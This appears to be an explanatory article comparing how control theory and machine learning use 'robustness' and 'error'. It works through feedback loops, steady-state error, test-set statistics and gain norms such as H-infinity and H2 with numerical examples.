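# Robustness and error in control theory and in machine learning

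## The feedback loop and the learned model

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a changing system behave as someone wants, for example how to keep a room warm or an aircraft level. Machine learning is the study of functions that a computer builds from examples, such as a function that takes a photograph and returns whether there is a person in it. Engineers now often combine the two by letting a learned function steer a vehicle or a robot, but the two fields use some of the same words, including "robust" and "error", with different meanings. Parrilo (2019), in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, dates the arrival of "robust" in statistics to the 1960s, in control to the 1980s and in machine learning to about 2015.

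A learned component can have a low average error on fresh examples, even when noise is added to them, and a machine-learning researcher would reasonably call it accurate and robust. Connected to a machine, the same component can cause swings that grow until something breaks, and a control engineer would call it neither. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, warns that a small error on the training examples does not in general ensure that a controller learned from data will behave well once it runs. Conversely, a crude controller can keep a whole family of machines steady even if it imitates a skilled operator poorly.

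### The parts of a loop

A room with a heater and a thermostat has all the parts of a control system. The plant is the system to be controlled, here the room and its heater. Engineers know a plant's behaviour only approximately, since nobody has an exact equation for a particular room. A thermometer supplies the measurement, and the number on the dial is the reference, the value the measurement should have. The thermostat is the controller, a rule that turns measurements into inputs to the plant. In its simplest form, the rule switches the heater on when the room is colder than the reference and off when it is warmer. A disturbance is any influence on the plant that the controller does not choose, such as an open window or a cold night.

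As Åström and Murray (2008) point out in *Feedback Systems*, a good thermostat also switches the heater off a little before the room reaches the reference. Heat takes time to spread, so switching off early avoids wide swings in temperature. The same delay explains why engineers speak of a plant's state, the set of variables that captures whatever in the past matters for predicting the future. A room's state includes the radiator's temperature as well as the air's, because a hot radiator goes on warming the air after the heater has stopped.

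The thermostat works in closed loop because switching the heater changes the temperatures it will measure later. A heater on a timer works in open loop because it runs from six to eight whatever the room's temperature. An engineer can also open the loop by feeding the thermostat a recording of last winter's temperatures and noting when it switches. This case matters more for the comparison with machine learning. The thermostat responds as it always does, but its responses cannot change the next temperature on the recording.

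Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining the two fields, write the general arrangement in a form that amounts to three lines:

next state = f(state, input, disturbance)

measurement = h(state, measurement noise)

input = π(measurement, reference)

The function π is the controller. People trained in machine learning usually call it a policy.

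Feedback can keep a system's behaviour nearly the same when the system itself varies, which is roughly what control engineers mean by robustness. Åström and Murray show a cruise controller taking a car from 25 to 30 metres per second in about five seconds whether the car weighs 1,000 or 3,000 kilograms, although the controller responds only to the gap between actual and desired speed and does not measure the weight. Feedback can also make a system unstable. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker howls because each pass round the loop amplifies the sound, though neither device would howl alone. In their textbook's informal definition, a loop is stable if bounded disturbances give bounded errors.

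### One line of arithmetic

Many of the ideas in the comparison already show up in a plant whose state is a single number. Write x(t) for the state at step t, u(t) for the input and w(t) for the disturbance, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), with a = 1.1 and b = 1.

Without input, the state of the plant is multiplied by a at each step, and b is the strength of the input. The reference is zero and the controller measures the state exactly. With a = 1.1 and no input, any departure from zero grows by 10% at each step. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 is a closer example of this than a heated room. Åström and Murray recount that the brothers accepted an unstable aeroplane to gain manoeuvrability, so the pilot had to keep adjusting the rudder to avoid crashing. A warm room with the heater off drifts back towards the outside temperature, so its a would be below 1.

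Now add the simplest useful controller, u(t) = −k x(t), which pushes against the state in proportion to its size. Substituting it into the equation gives

x(t+1) = a x(t) − bk x(t) + w(t) = (a − bk) x(t) + w(t).

The closed loop therefore multiplies the state by a − bk at each step and adds the disturbance's contribution. Without disturbances, the state after t steps is (a − bk)^t times its starting value, which shrinks to zero exactly when a − bk lies between −1 and 1. For the numbers above, this means k must lie between 0.1 and 2.1. Choosing k = 0.2 gives 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the state shrinks by 10% per step instead of growing by 10%.

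| k | a − bk | State after 10 steps, starting from 1 | State after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 1.1 | 2.59 | 117 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | −0.9 | 0.35, changing sign at every step | 0.005 |
| 2.2 | −1.1 | 2.59, changing sign at every step | 117 |

The last row shows the same instability that makes a microphone howl. The controller pushes in the right direction every time, but so hard that the system passes zero and ends up farther from it than before.

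Disturbances change the picture without spoiling it. With k = 0.2 the state at time t is

x(t) = 0.9^t x(0) + w(t−1) + 0.9 w(t−2) + 0.81 w(t−3) + … + 0.9^(t−1) w(0).

The effects of the starting value and of each old disturbance fade, while new disturbances keep arriving. If the factor were exactly 1, nothing in the sum would fade. Some definitions still count that case as stable because an undisturbed state stays where it is, but a constant disturbance would make the state grow without limit, so the inequality is strict.

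What an engineer can guarantee about x(t) depends on what she assumes about the disturbance w. Schoellig and colleagues distinguish two common assumptions. The first is that w never exceeds some limit. The state of a stable loop then ends up within a band around zero whose width depends on that limit. The second is that w is random with a known spread. The state's average squared distance from zero then stays bounded, which is a weaker guarantee. If the noise follows a bell curve, it has no largest value, so the state will eventually leave any fixed band.

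### A function fitted to examples

A learned model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets from examples. Suppose the owner of the thermostat logs the temperature, the heater setting and the temperature an hour later for 1,000 hours. She wants to predict the later temperature from the other two values. She picks a form for the function, say a multiple of the temperature plus a multiple of the heater setting, and the computer finds the two multipliers that minimize the average squared error over 800 of the hours, called the training set. Control engineers have long fitted models to plants this way, which they call system identification. A neural network may have millions of parameters instead of two, but the steps for fitting and scoring it are broadly the same.

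The owner keeps the other 200 hours, the test set, out of the fitting because error on the training set can be misleading. A lookup table that returns the recorded answer for every training hour has no error on the training set, but it is useless at a temperature that the log does not contain. The average miss on the test set (the test error) shows how well the function does on examples that were not used to fit it. The online text *Estimating the risk with a test sample* states that this score is a fair estimate when the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source. The owner can break these conditions by accident. If she compares ten models on the 200 hours and keeps the best, the test hours have helped to choose the model, and its score will make it look better than it is. Practitioners therefore usually set aside a third portion of the data for such choices and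 use the test set last.

A learned function can enter a control loop in two ways. In what Schoellig and colleagues call the indirect approach, the function models the plant, as the owner's function does, and an engineer designs a controller around it. The engineer has to find a way to use the model without trusting it unconditionally. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, counts this among the basic concerns of control theory. In the direct approach, the function is the controller, and the computer fits it to records of what a good operator did. Both approaches test the function on recorded data, so the test score measures open-loop performance.

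### How large is a signal?

Whether a disturbance or the error it causes is large depends on how one measures size. A norm is a rule that assigns a single nonnegative number to a signal or any other list of numbers. Only the signal that is zero throughout may have norm zero. Multiplying a signal by a number must multiply its norm by that number's absolute value, and the norm of a sum of two signals may not exceed the sum of their norms. Many rules meet these conditions, including the peak norm and the energy norm. The peak norm is the signal's largest absolute value. The energy norm is the square root of what engineers call the signal's energy, the sum of its squared values.

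Peak and energy can rank the same two draughts in opposite orders. A door that opens once might change a room's temperature by 3 degrees in a single step, while a leaking window changes it by half a degree in each of 100 steps. The door's peak is six times the window's, 3 against 0.5. But the door's energy is 3² = 9 and the window's is 100 × 0.5² = 25, so their energy norms are 3 and 5. If the window leaks for ever, its peak is still 0.5 while its energy grows without bound. A guarantee for all disturbances of limited energy therefore does not cover a small draught that never stops, and a designer who must deal with such draughts would do better to ask for a guarantee in terms of peaks.

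The choice of norm matters just as much for the inputs to a learned model. In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 makes a change that few viewers would notice, while turning one pixel from black to white leaves a visible speck. Both changes have energy norm 1, but in the peak norm the first is a hundred times smaller than the second. Saying that a classifier tolerates "small" changes therefore means very little without specifying the norm.

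### What a claim covers, and where it holds

Two questions help clarify a claim about robustness or error. The first is whether it covers a single case, an average over many cases, or every member of a set. In the running example, an engineer can simulate the loop with k = 0.2 against one recorded disturbance, calculate the average squared state when w is random, or show that the loop is stable for every a between 1.05 and 1.15, because a − bk then lies between 0.85 and 0.95. Control theory uses more than one of these kinds of claim. According to *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026), classical linear control typically certifies a single controller, and robust control certifies against a worst-case set.

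In *Machine learning in the wild*, an interview by Beyer (2015), Benjamin Recht, who works on both control theory and machine learning, illustrates the difference between average and worst cases with the sum of twenty numbers, each 1 or −1. The largest possible sum is 20. If coin flips choose the numbers, the sum is zero on average and typically four or five away from it, and the chance of reaching 20 is about one in a million. Recht says machine-learning researchers almost always model errors as random, which lets them average the errors out over large datasets. Some have since studied worst cases too, but his description still fits an ordinary test error. The averaging depends on the flips being independent. If one flip sets all twenty numbers, the sum still averages zero but is always 20 or −20.

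An average can also make a system look better than it is when failures are serious. Parrilo gives the example of aviation, where a success rate of 99.9 per cent across the 90,000 daily flights in the United States would mean 90 crashes a day. But Recht does not want to rely on worst-case claims alone, because the worst case may be a poor guide to what actually happens, and a controller that guards against everything may do very little.

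The other question is whether the claim concerns a component alone or the loop that contains it. For an image search, judging the component alone is reasonable, since an odd result does no real harm and has little effect on the next query. In a loop, the two judgements can differ even in the one-number example. Suppose that a skilled operator uses k = 0.2 and that two attempts to copy her have k = 0.09 and k = 1.1. At x = 1, the first copy's input differs from hers by 0.11 and the second's by 0.9, so the first imitates her much better. Yet the first gives a closed-loop factor of 1.01, and the state doubles about every 70 steps. The second gives a factor of zero and brings the state to zero in one step, though it uses far larger inputs.

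A learned controller also affects which states it receives, because each input it sends changes the next state. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) calls the performance lost when a network trained on recordings is placed in a loop and shifts the states it receives "Action Error". The network's errors at successive steps then need not be independent, and an average over a recording can miss how they accumulate.

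## Error as a signal over time and error as an average over examples

When a control engineer asks about the error in a loop, the answer is a curve. Tracking error is the reference minus the measured output at each moment:

e(t) = r(t) − y(t).

In control theory, error is a signal that changes over time. After someone turns up a thermostat, the gap between the set temperature and the actual temperature starts large, shrinks over the next minutes and perhaps changes sign before it settles. In machine learning, error is usually one number, which a researcher gets by scoring a model on many examples and averaging the scores. Control engineers also summarize the error signal with single numbers, some of which are averages of the same kind, so the two notions can look more similar than they are.

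### Transient and steady-state error

A heated room can have the same form as the one-number plant of the previous section. Let y(t) be its temperature after t minutes, in degrees above the outside, and suppose that

y(t+1) = 0.995 y(t) + 0.005 u(t).

With the heater off, the room loses 0.5% of its extra warmth each minute. The units of u are such that a constant setting of 20 eventually holds the room 20 degrees above the outside. The controller is u(t) = 99 e(t), the room starts at the outside temperature, and the reference jumps to 20. Substituting y = 20 − e gives

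e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + 0.1, so e(t) = 19.8 × 0.5^t + 0.2.

The error is the sum of a transient error, 19.8 × 0.5^t, which fades, and a steady-state error of 0.2 degrees, which stays. This controller cannot eliminate the steady-state error, because with no error the heater would be off and the room would cool.

The arithmetic leaves out the heater's limits. The controller's first setting is 1,980, a hundred times its final setting of 19.8. A real heater would instead run at full power for a while, so the transient would last longer, but the room would still end 0.2 degrees short of the target.

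### The sensitivity function

The steady-state error is 1% of the reference, and there is a general formula behind that figure. If a linear system receives a steady sine wave, its output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a delay. The system's transfer function gives both changes at each frequency as one complex number. A constant signal has frequency zero, and there the transfer function is just the ratio of output to input. Write P for the plant's transfer function, C for the controller's, and capital letters for the signals at a given frequency. Then Y = PU, U = CE and E = R − Y. Putting the first two into the third gives E = R − PCE, and therefore

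E = S R, where S = 1/(1 + PC).

S is the sensitivity function. In the heated room, P is 1 at frequency zero and C is 99, so the loop gain PC is 99 and S is 1/100. If the heater were half as strong as the engineer assumed, the loop gain would fall to 49.5 and the error would rise only to about 2%.

A higher loop gain gives a smaller steady-state error, but many plants become unstable before the gain reaches 99. Åström and Murray give the example of a plant with three identical lags in series. Controller gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave steady-state errors of 50%, 33% and 17%. The response oscillates more as the gain rises, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8. With a purely proportional controller, the steady-state error therefore stays above 1/9, or 11%.

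S also depends on how fast the reference changes. For the heated room one can calculate it at any frequency:

| Reference | Size of the error relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1% |
| Swings once a day | 1.3% |
| Swings once an hour | 21% |
| Swings once every six minutes | 115% |

In the last row, the controller does worse than an idle heater, which would leave an error of exactly 100%. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) uses the formula to set a specification that the size of S times the size of the reference must stay below a stated bound. If the reference swings by 2 degrees and the bound is half a degree, S must be below 25%, so the room meets the specification for hourly swings but not for six-minute ones. Designers can lower S at some frequencies, but this generally raises it at others.

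According to *Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on industrial controllers, S is also the ratio of the output with feedback to the output without it, under the same disturbance. Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at frequencies where the magnitude of S is below 1 and amplifies it where the magnitude is above 1.

### Removing the steady-state error

An engineer can remove the last 0.2 degrees without a higher gain by letting the controller add up past errors:

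u(t) = 99 e(t) + k_i × (the sum of all errors before t).

This is integral action. If the loop settles, u and e are both constant. But the sum, and therefore u, keeps changing as long as e is not zero, so e must be zero. Åström and Murray note that this argument requires the loop to have an equilibrium but does not require the plant to be linear. In terms of the sensitivity function, S is zero at frequency zero because the controller's gain there is infinite. Boyd points out in *Integral action* that this holds whatever the plant's steady-state gain, provided the loop stays stable, so a heater at half strength would still bring the room to exactly 20 degrees.

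| Minutes after the step | Error with u = 99e | Error with integral action, k_i = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 10.10 | 10.10 |
| 3 | 2.68 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Long run | 0.20 | 0 |

To hold the room at 20 degrees, the heater needs a setting of 20. Once the error is zero, the whole setting comes from k_i times the sum of the errors, so the errors must add up to 20/k_i. With k_i = 0.5 the total is 40, which is roughly their sum as they fall to zero. With k_i = 1 the total has to be 20, but the first three errors alone add up to 35. Later errors must then be negative, so the room overshoots by almost 0.2 degrees and takes hours to come back. At k_i = 100 the loop is no longer stable.

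The proof assumes a constant reference, and integral action can leave an error when the reference keeps changing. Suppose the reference rises by 0.1 degrees every minute. The heater setting must eventually rise at the same rate. A steady error e raises the setting by k_i e per minute, so with k_i = 0.5 the room trails the reference by 0.2 degrees for as long as the rise lasts. The lecture notes *PI control* explain that one integrator removes the error for a step but leaves a finite error for a steady ramp, and that removing this error takes a second integrator. One is enough for most industrial purposes. Åström and Murray cite a survey of over 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers used only a proportional term and an integral term.

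### Measured error and true error

The controller acts on the measured output, which may differ from the real one. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, integral action brings the reading to the setpoint of 20 degrees and the measured error to zero, but the room is at 19. Without integral action, the room temperature would drop by 0.99 degrees and the measured error would change by only 0.01. Feedback that strongly suppresses other disturbances passes almost all of a sensor's offset into the room temperature.

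A third kind of error concerns what the controller knows. Many controllers compute an estimate of the plant's state from the measurements, and the state-estimation error is the true state minus this estimate. Take the unstable plant of the previous section, x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with measurement y(t) = x(t) + n(t), where n is sensor noise. An estimator can run a copy of the plant and correct it by a fraction l of the difference between measurement and estimate:

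estimate(t+1) = 1.1 estimate(t) + u(t) + l × (y(t) − estimate(t)).

Subtracting this from the plant's equation gives, for the estimation error ε,

ε(t+1) = (1.1 − l) ε(t) + w(t) − l n(t).

The input u cancels out of the estimation error, so with l = 0.6 and no noise or disturbance, the error halves at every step whatever the controller does. If the controller does nothing, the state grows by 10% a step even as the estimate of it becomes more accurate. Estimation error is more like error in machine learning than tracking error is, because it measures how far an estimate is from the actual value, rather than how far the actual value is from the desired one.

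### Summarizing a curve in one number

To compare two controllers, an engineer has to reduce each error curve to a few numbers. *Controller Design* lists the usual ones for a step change in the reference. Overshoot is how far the output's first peak exceeds its final value, as a percentage of that value, and industrial specifications commonly cap it at 8 to 10%. Settling time is how long the output takes to come within some percentage of its final value, often 2%, and stay there. The final value can differ from the reference, so the heated room without integral action has a settling time of six minutes even though it settles at the wrong temperature.

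Other summaries add up the whole curve. In continuous time they are integrals, and in steps they are sums:

- integrated error: the sum of e(t)
- integrated absolute error: the sum of |e(t)|
- integrated squared error: the sum of e(t)²
- time-weighted absolute error: the sum of t |e(t)|

The integrated error can be small even when the errors themselves are large, because positive and negative errors cancel. *Controller Design* describes the integrated error as a natural choice when the product goes into a mixing tank, where excesses and shortfalls blend, but cautions that it may be very misleading in other cases.

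Two United States Air Force engineers, Graham and Lathrop, compared eight such criteria in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response* (1953). They asked which damping each criterion would select for a system that behaves like a weight on a spring with friction. At a damping ratio ζ of zero the weight swings forever, and from ζ = 1 it no longer overshoots. In suitable units, the integrated error after a step is 2ζ, which is smallest for the system that never stops swinging. The integrated squared error is ζ + 1/(4ζ), which is smallest at ζ = 0.5. Absolute error, with or without time weighting, gave about 0.7, the value that engineers already thought best. For a system with one more state variable, the squared and unweighted absolute errors no longer selected a good design, but the time-weighted absolute error still did.

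The heated room suggests why time weighting helps. With integral action and k_i = 0.5, its squared errors add up to about 537, and 400 of that comes from the first instant, before any heater could have an effect. Time weighting multiplies that error by zero. Squaring also gives small persistent errors little weight. The 0.2 degrees that remain without integral action add 0.04 per minute, so they would take about nine days to add as much as the first few minutes. But Graham and Lathrop had no independent measure of a good response. They judged the criteria by whether the selected curves rose fast and overshot little, as experienced engineers would want, so their result supports time weighting only for people who want that kind of response.

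All these numbers also depend on which input the engineer tries. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, gives an example of an unstable plant whose controller cancels the instability on paper. After a unit step in the reference, the error decays smoothly as exp(−t), and every criterion above gives a good score. After a unit step in a disturbance at the plant's input, the output grows without limit and is 74 units off after five units of time. Åström advises looking at all the responses, including those to disturbances and sensor noise.

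### Loss, risk and the generalization gap

In machine learning the basic quantity is the loss, a penalty for one answer on one example. Since x and y already stand for a state and an output, write v for the example's input, z for its label (the answer that counts as correct) and g for the model. Squared loss is (g(v) − z)². Zero-one loss is 1 if g(v) differs from z and 0 otherwise. Writing ℓ for whichever loss the researcher has chosen, the expected risk is

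R(g) = E[ℓ(g(v), z)],

where E stands for the average over the distribution from which examples come. With zero-one loss, as in the lecture slides *Empirical risk minimization*, this is the probability that the model makes a mistake on a fresh example. Nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution. The empirical risk replaces it with an average over N training examples:

R̂(g) = (1/N) × the sum of ℓ(g(v_i), z_i) for i = 1 to N.

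The generalization gap is R(g) − R̂(g). The test error has the same formula as the empirical risk, with n held-out examples in place of the training set, so a researcher can estimate the gap by subtracting the empirical risk from the test error. If a model makes mistakes on 0.2% of its training examples and 1% of its test examples, the estimated gap is 0.8 percentage points. A bad model can also have a small gap. For example, a model that always gives the same answer may be wrong on 30% of the examples in both sets, with a gap close to zero.

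Terminology varies. Fabiani, for instance, uses "generalization error" for the expected risk and reserves "gap" for the difference. He also stresses that a trained model's expected risk is random, because the model depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. With a different 800 hours of data, the thermostat's owner would have got a slightly different function with a different risk.

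### How far to trust a test score

Suppose that a model gets 100 of 10,000 test examples wrong. Its test error is 1%, but another 10,000 examples would have given a somewhat different figure. If the examples are independent and the model's true probability of a mistake is p, the standard deviation of the test error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is about 0.2 percentage points here, giving a range of 0.8% to 1.2%. Such intervals contain the true risk for about 95% of test sets. Halving the width requires four times as many examples. If a second model scores 1.1% on a separate test set of the same size, the interval for the difference extends about 0.28 points either way, so the gap of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance. The formula fails when there are few or no mistakes,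 so it is unreliable for estimating the risk of rare failures.

The formula also relies heavily on the examples being independent. Suppose that the 10,000 examples are video frames, 100 from each of 100 recordings, and that the model gets all the frames of a recording right or all of them wrong. The test set then holds only 100 independent results, so the margin is about 2 points instead of 0.2, which is larger than the measured error itself. Real frames are less alike than that, but even a correlation of 0.1 between mistakes within a recording makes the 10,000 frames equivalent to about 920 independent examples and raises the margin to about 0.6 points.

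### The same score for different errors

Two robot arms each follow a path that runs 5 centimetres from a wall for 100 steps. One arm is 1 centimetre too close to the wall at every step. The other is off by 10 centimetres at the first step and follows the path exactly after that.

| Summary | Off by 1 at 100 steps | Off by 10 at one step |
|---|---|---|
| Summed square | 100 | 100 |
| Mean square | 1 | 1 |
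| Summed absolute error | 100 | 10 |
| Time-weighted absolute error, counting steps from 1 | 5,050 | 10 |
| Largest error | 1 | 10 |
| Stays within the limit of 5 | Yes | No |

A researcher who treated the 100 steps as a test set would calculate a mean squared error of 1 for both arms. Absolute error would favour the arm that hits the wall, and time-weighted absolute error would favour it more strongly. That preference makes sense if the arms are painting in open space, where a single slip matters less than a line that is wrong throughout.

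A different loss, equal to 1 when the error exceeds 5 centimetres and 0 otherwise, would separate the two, with scores of 0 and 1%. The limit can therefore be expressed as a loss in machine learning, but the score still averages the violations, and 1% would be good in many applications. The engineer requires the largest error to stay below 5 centimetres, so a single step over the limit violates the requirement.

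### Where the two kinds of error differ

Boyd, in *Feedback*, describes the control loop as a circle in which the tracking error affects the output and the output affects the error. If the thermometer in the heated room reads one degree too high for a single minute, the room is about 0.5 degrees colder a minute later than it would otherwise have been, 0.25 degrees colder the minute after that, and so on. The effects add up to 0.99 degree-minutes. On a test set, the researcher records a mistake on one example, and it has no effect on the next. Training does form a loop, because the computer uses the losses on the training examples to adjust the parameters. But Fabiani observes that a standard measure of how much a learning algorithm depends on single examples covers only a "snapshot" of the last step. It leaves out the transient, which a control engineer would also want to see.

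Errors in a loop are also related in time. Boyd notes in *Dynamic analysis of feedback* that the current input to a system with memory affects future outputs, so one minute's error is a good guide to the next minute's. The usual way of calculating the uncertainty of an average test score assumes independent examples, so it fails here. In the previous section's loop with k = 0.2, each state is 0.9 times the last plus a new disturbance. If the disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve, the average of 10,000 consecutive squared states is about as uncertain as an average of 1,050 independent ones. To get independent examples, an engineer can run the loop many times from fresh starts, with fresh disturbances, and count each run as one example. A hundred runs of 100 steps then give 100 independent scores, and each score can be the run's largest error or its mean squared error.

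Finally, a reference is chosen, whereas a label records the right answer. The thermostat has the reference while it runs, so it can subtract the measurement from it every minute. A classifier in use has no label to compare its answer with, because it is used where the label is unknown. The loss can also be zero when the tracking error is large. If a model correctly predicts that the room will be five degrees too cold in an hour, its loss is zero, but the tracking error is still five degrees. When a learned controller imitates an operator, the label is the operator's heater setting, and neither the reference nor the room's response appears in the loss.

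## Gain, the largest output an input can cause

The score for an error curve depends on the input that produced it, so control engineers often consider every input and find the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. This ratio is the system's gain. Gain is a worst-case measure. Control theory also has an average measure, the H2 norm, and the two can differ greatly for the same loop.

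### Systems as maps between signals

To define gain, treat a system as a map from whole input signals to whole output signals, regardless of what happens inside. The running example with k = 0.2 is the closed loop

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t).

The system's input here is the entire sequence of disturbances, and its output is the entire sequence of states. One input can have many outputs, because the output may also depend on the initial state (Megretski, 2004). When working with gains, engineers usually remove this ambiguity by setting the initial state to zero.

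Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, trace this way of thinking to Black's electronic feedback amplifier of 1927 and to the methods for linear loops that Nyquist and Bode then developed at Bell Laboratories. In the late 1950s and the 1960s several researchers extended it to nonlinear systems. One of them, Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions that guarantee the "boundedness and continuity" of a feedback system, without assuming at the outset that it is linear. Boundedness means roughly that limited inputs do not cause unlimited outputs, and continuity that nearly equal inputs cause nearly equal outputs. Gain measures the former:

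gain = the supremum of ‖output‖ / ‖input‖ over all inputs except zero,

where ‖ ‖ is whatever norm the engineer has chosen. The supremum is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. The definition needs it because the ratios may creep towards a limit without any input reaching it, as they do in the running example.

### Energy gain and peak gain

A short argument bounds the gain of the running example. Each state is 0.9 times the previous state plus a disturbance, and shifting a signal by one step does not change its norm. By the rules for norms,

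‖x‖ ≤ 0.9 ‖x‖ + ‖w‖, and therefore ‖x‖ ≤ 10 ‖w‖.

The last step would fail if ‖x‖ were infinite. Teel and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting both signals off at some time and requiring the inequality for every cut-off. Nothing in the argument depends on whether the norm is energy or peak, so the energy gain and the peak gain are both at most 10. (Engineers also call them the L2 gain and the peak-to-peak gain.)

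A constant push shows that no smaller number will do. If w is 1 at every step, the state goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. The peak ratio therefore approaches 10 as well. For the energy ratio, the push has to stop at some point, since a signal that never ends has infinite energy:

| Length of a push of size 1 | Peak of state / peak of push | Energy norm of state / energy norm of push |
|---|---|---|
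| 1 step | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| 10 steps | 6.51 | 6.19 |
| 100 steps | 10.00 | 9.51 |
| 1,000 steps | 10.00 | 9.95 |

Another way to handle an endless push is to replace energy with the root-mean-square (RMS) value, the square root of the average squared value over time. *Input-output gains of linear periodic discrete-time systems* (Mirabbasi, Francis and Chen, 1996) proves that the largest RMS ratio equals the largest energy ratio for linear systems that vary periodically, which was already known for linear systems that do not vary. A constant push of 1 has an RMS value of 1 and causes a state with an RMS value of 10, so it attains the energy gain without the need to take a limit.

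For a linear system there is also a direct formula for the peak gain. The state in the example is a weighted sum of past disturbances, with coefficients 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If no disturbance exceeds 1 in size, the state is largest when they all equal 1, which gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the peak gain is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the worst input changes sign to match any negative ones. The sum has infinitely many terms, but *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (1992) gives simple bounds on the remainder after any number of terms, so a computer can stop once the remainder is small enough. In the example, the first 50 terms add up to 9.95, leaving 0.05.

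### The H-infinity norm

The energy gain of a stable linear system equals its H-infinity norm, the peak magnitude of its transfer function over all frequencies. This is because, by Parseval's theorem, a signal's energy is the sum of the energies of its component sine waves. A linear system multiplies the energy at each frequency by the squared magnitude of its transfer function there. The total energy can therefore grow by at most a factor of the peak squared, and an input with nearly all its energy close to the peak frequency comes close to that limit.

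In the running example, the magnitude is 10 for a constant disturbance, 3.2 for one that repeats every 20 steps and 0.53 for one that changes sign at every step. If the controller uses k = 2.0 instead, the closed-loop factor becomes −0.9. The gain is still 10, but now the disturbance that changes sign at every step drives the state towards a size of 10, while a constant push of 1 moves it only to 0.53. An engineer who tested both loops only with constant pushes would wrongly conclude that the second was about nineteen times better at rejecting disturbances.

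The sensitivity function also has an H-infinity norm. For the heated room with u = 99e, it is 1.33, so the energy norm of the tracking error can be up to a third larger than that of the reference. The worst reference changes sign every minute, but for a constant reference the same controller keeps the error to 1%.

The corresponding design problem is to find a controller that makes the closed loop's H-infinity norm small. Doyle, Glover and Khargonekar (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, compare this problem to a game in which one player picks the disturbance to make the output large and the other picks the control input to keep it small. They also note that calculating the norm requires a search, in which the engineer guesses a value, tests whether the norm is below it, and adjusts the guess.

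Energy gain and peak gain need not agree as they do in the running example. Take an amplifier whose output is

y(t) = w(t) + w(t−1) − w(t−2).

The amplifier's peak gain is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but its H-infinity norm is √5, or about 2.24. If it clips any output above 2.5, a technician who feeds it steady sine waves of amplitude 1 will never see it clip, at any frequency. But the successive inputs −1, 1, 1 will make it clip, because they would otherwise produce an output of 3.

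The gap cannot be arbitrarily wide for a simple system. In *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987), Boyd and Doyle prove that the peak gain is at most 2n + 1 times the H-infinity norm, where n is the number of state variables. The amplifier stores two past inputs, so n = 2 and the bound is about 11, well above the true peak gain of 3. Engineers who design for energy can therefore also bound the peaks, but for a system with 50 state variables the bound allows a peak gain 101 times the H-infinity norm.

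### The H2 norm

Suppose now that the disturbances are white noise of unit intensity: random, uncorrelated from one step to the next, with mean zero and variance 1. Let v be the variance of the state once the effect of the start has faded. The current state is uncorrelated with the new disturbance, so their variances add:

v = 0.81 v + 1, which gives v = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

The state's RMS value is the square root of this, about 2.29, which is the H2 norm of the loop. The white noise and a constant push of 1 both have an RMS value of 1, but the push moves the state more than four times as far because its effects add up at every step, while the effects of successive random disturbances partly cancel.

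The H2 norm is control theory's closest counterpart to an expected loss. If the loss is the squared state and the examples are disturbances drawn from white noise, the expected loss is 5.26, the square of the H2 norm. The control engineer assumes a distribution and can calculate this average exactly without running the loop, whereas a machine-learning researcher has to estimate it from a test set.

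The RMS value of 2.29 depends on the assumption that disturbances are uncorrelated from one step to the next. If they still have variance 1 but tend to persist, as gusts of wind do, with a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next, the state's RMS value rises to 7.1. Doyle and colleagues accordingly associate the H2 norm with signals that are fixed or have a fixed power spectrum (the distribution of a signal's power over frequencies), and the H-infinity norm with signals that can be anything up to a given size. An engineer who relies on the gain of 10 does not need to know how gusts correlate, but that gain may be far larger than any the loop will show in operation.

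The same number appears in the first row of the table above. The energy norm of the state after a single push of 1 is 2.29, because its square is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, the sum that gives the variance v. The number also has a worst-case meaning. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* associates H2 with the gain from the energy of the input to the peak of the output. If the disturbances have an energy norm of 1, no state in the example can exceed 2.29. The input that comes closest is a push that grows by a ninth at each step and then stops. A reader therefore needs to know both the norm and what the engineer assumes about the input to tell whether a claim concerns an average or a worst case.

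| Measure | What it compares | Value for factor 0.9 | Input that produces it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy gain (H-infinity norm) | Energy norm of output and input | 10 | Long constant push | Worst case |
| Peak gain | Peak of output and input | 10 | Constant push | Worst case |
| H2 norm | RMS output under unit white noise | 2.29 | White noise | Average |
| H2 norm, read as a gain | Peak of output and energy norm of input | 2.29 | Growing push that stops | Worst case |

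As a loop gets closer to instability, the worst case also grows faster than the average. With k = 0.11, the closed-loop factor is 0.99. Both gains rise from 10 to 100, while the H2 norm rises only from 2.29 to 7.1. Someone who watched the RMS value under random noise would notice the deterioration but underestimate the effect of a steady push.

### Input-to-state stability

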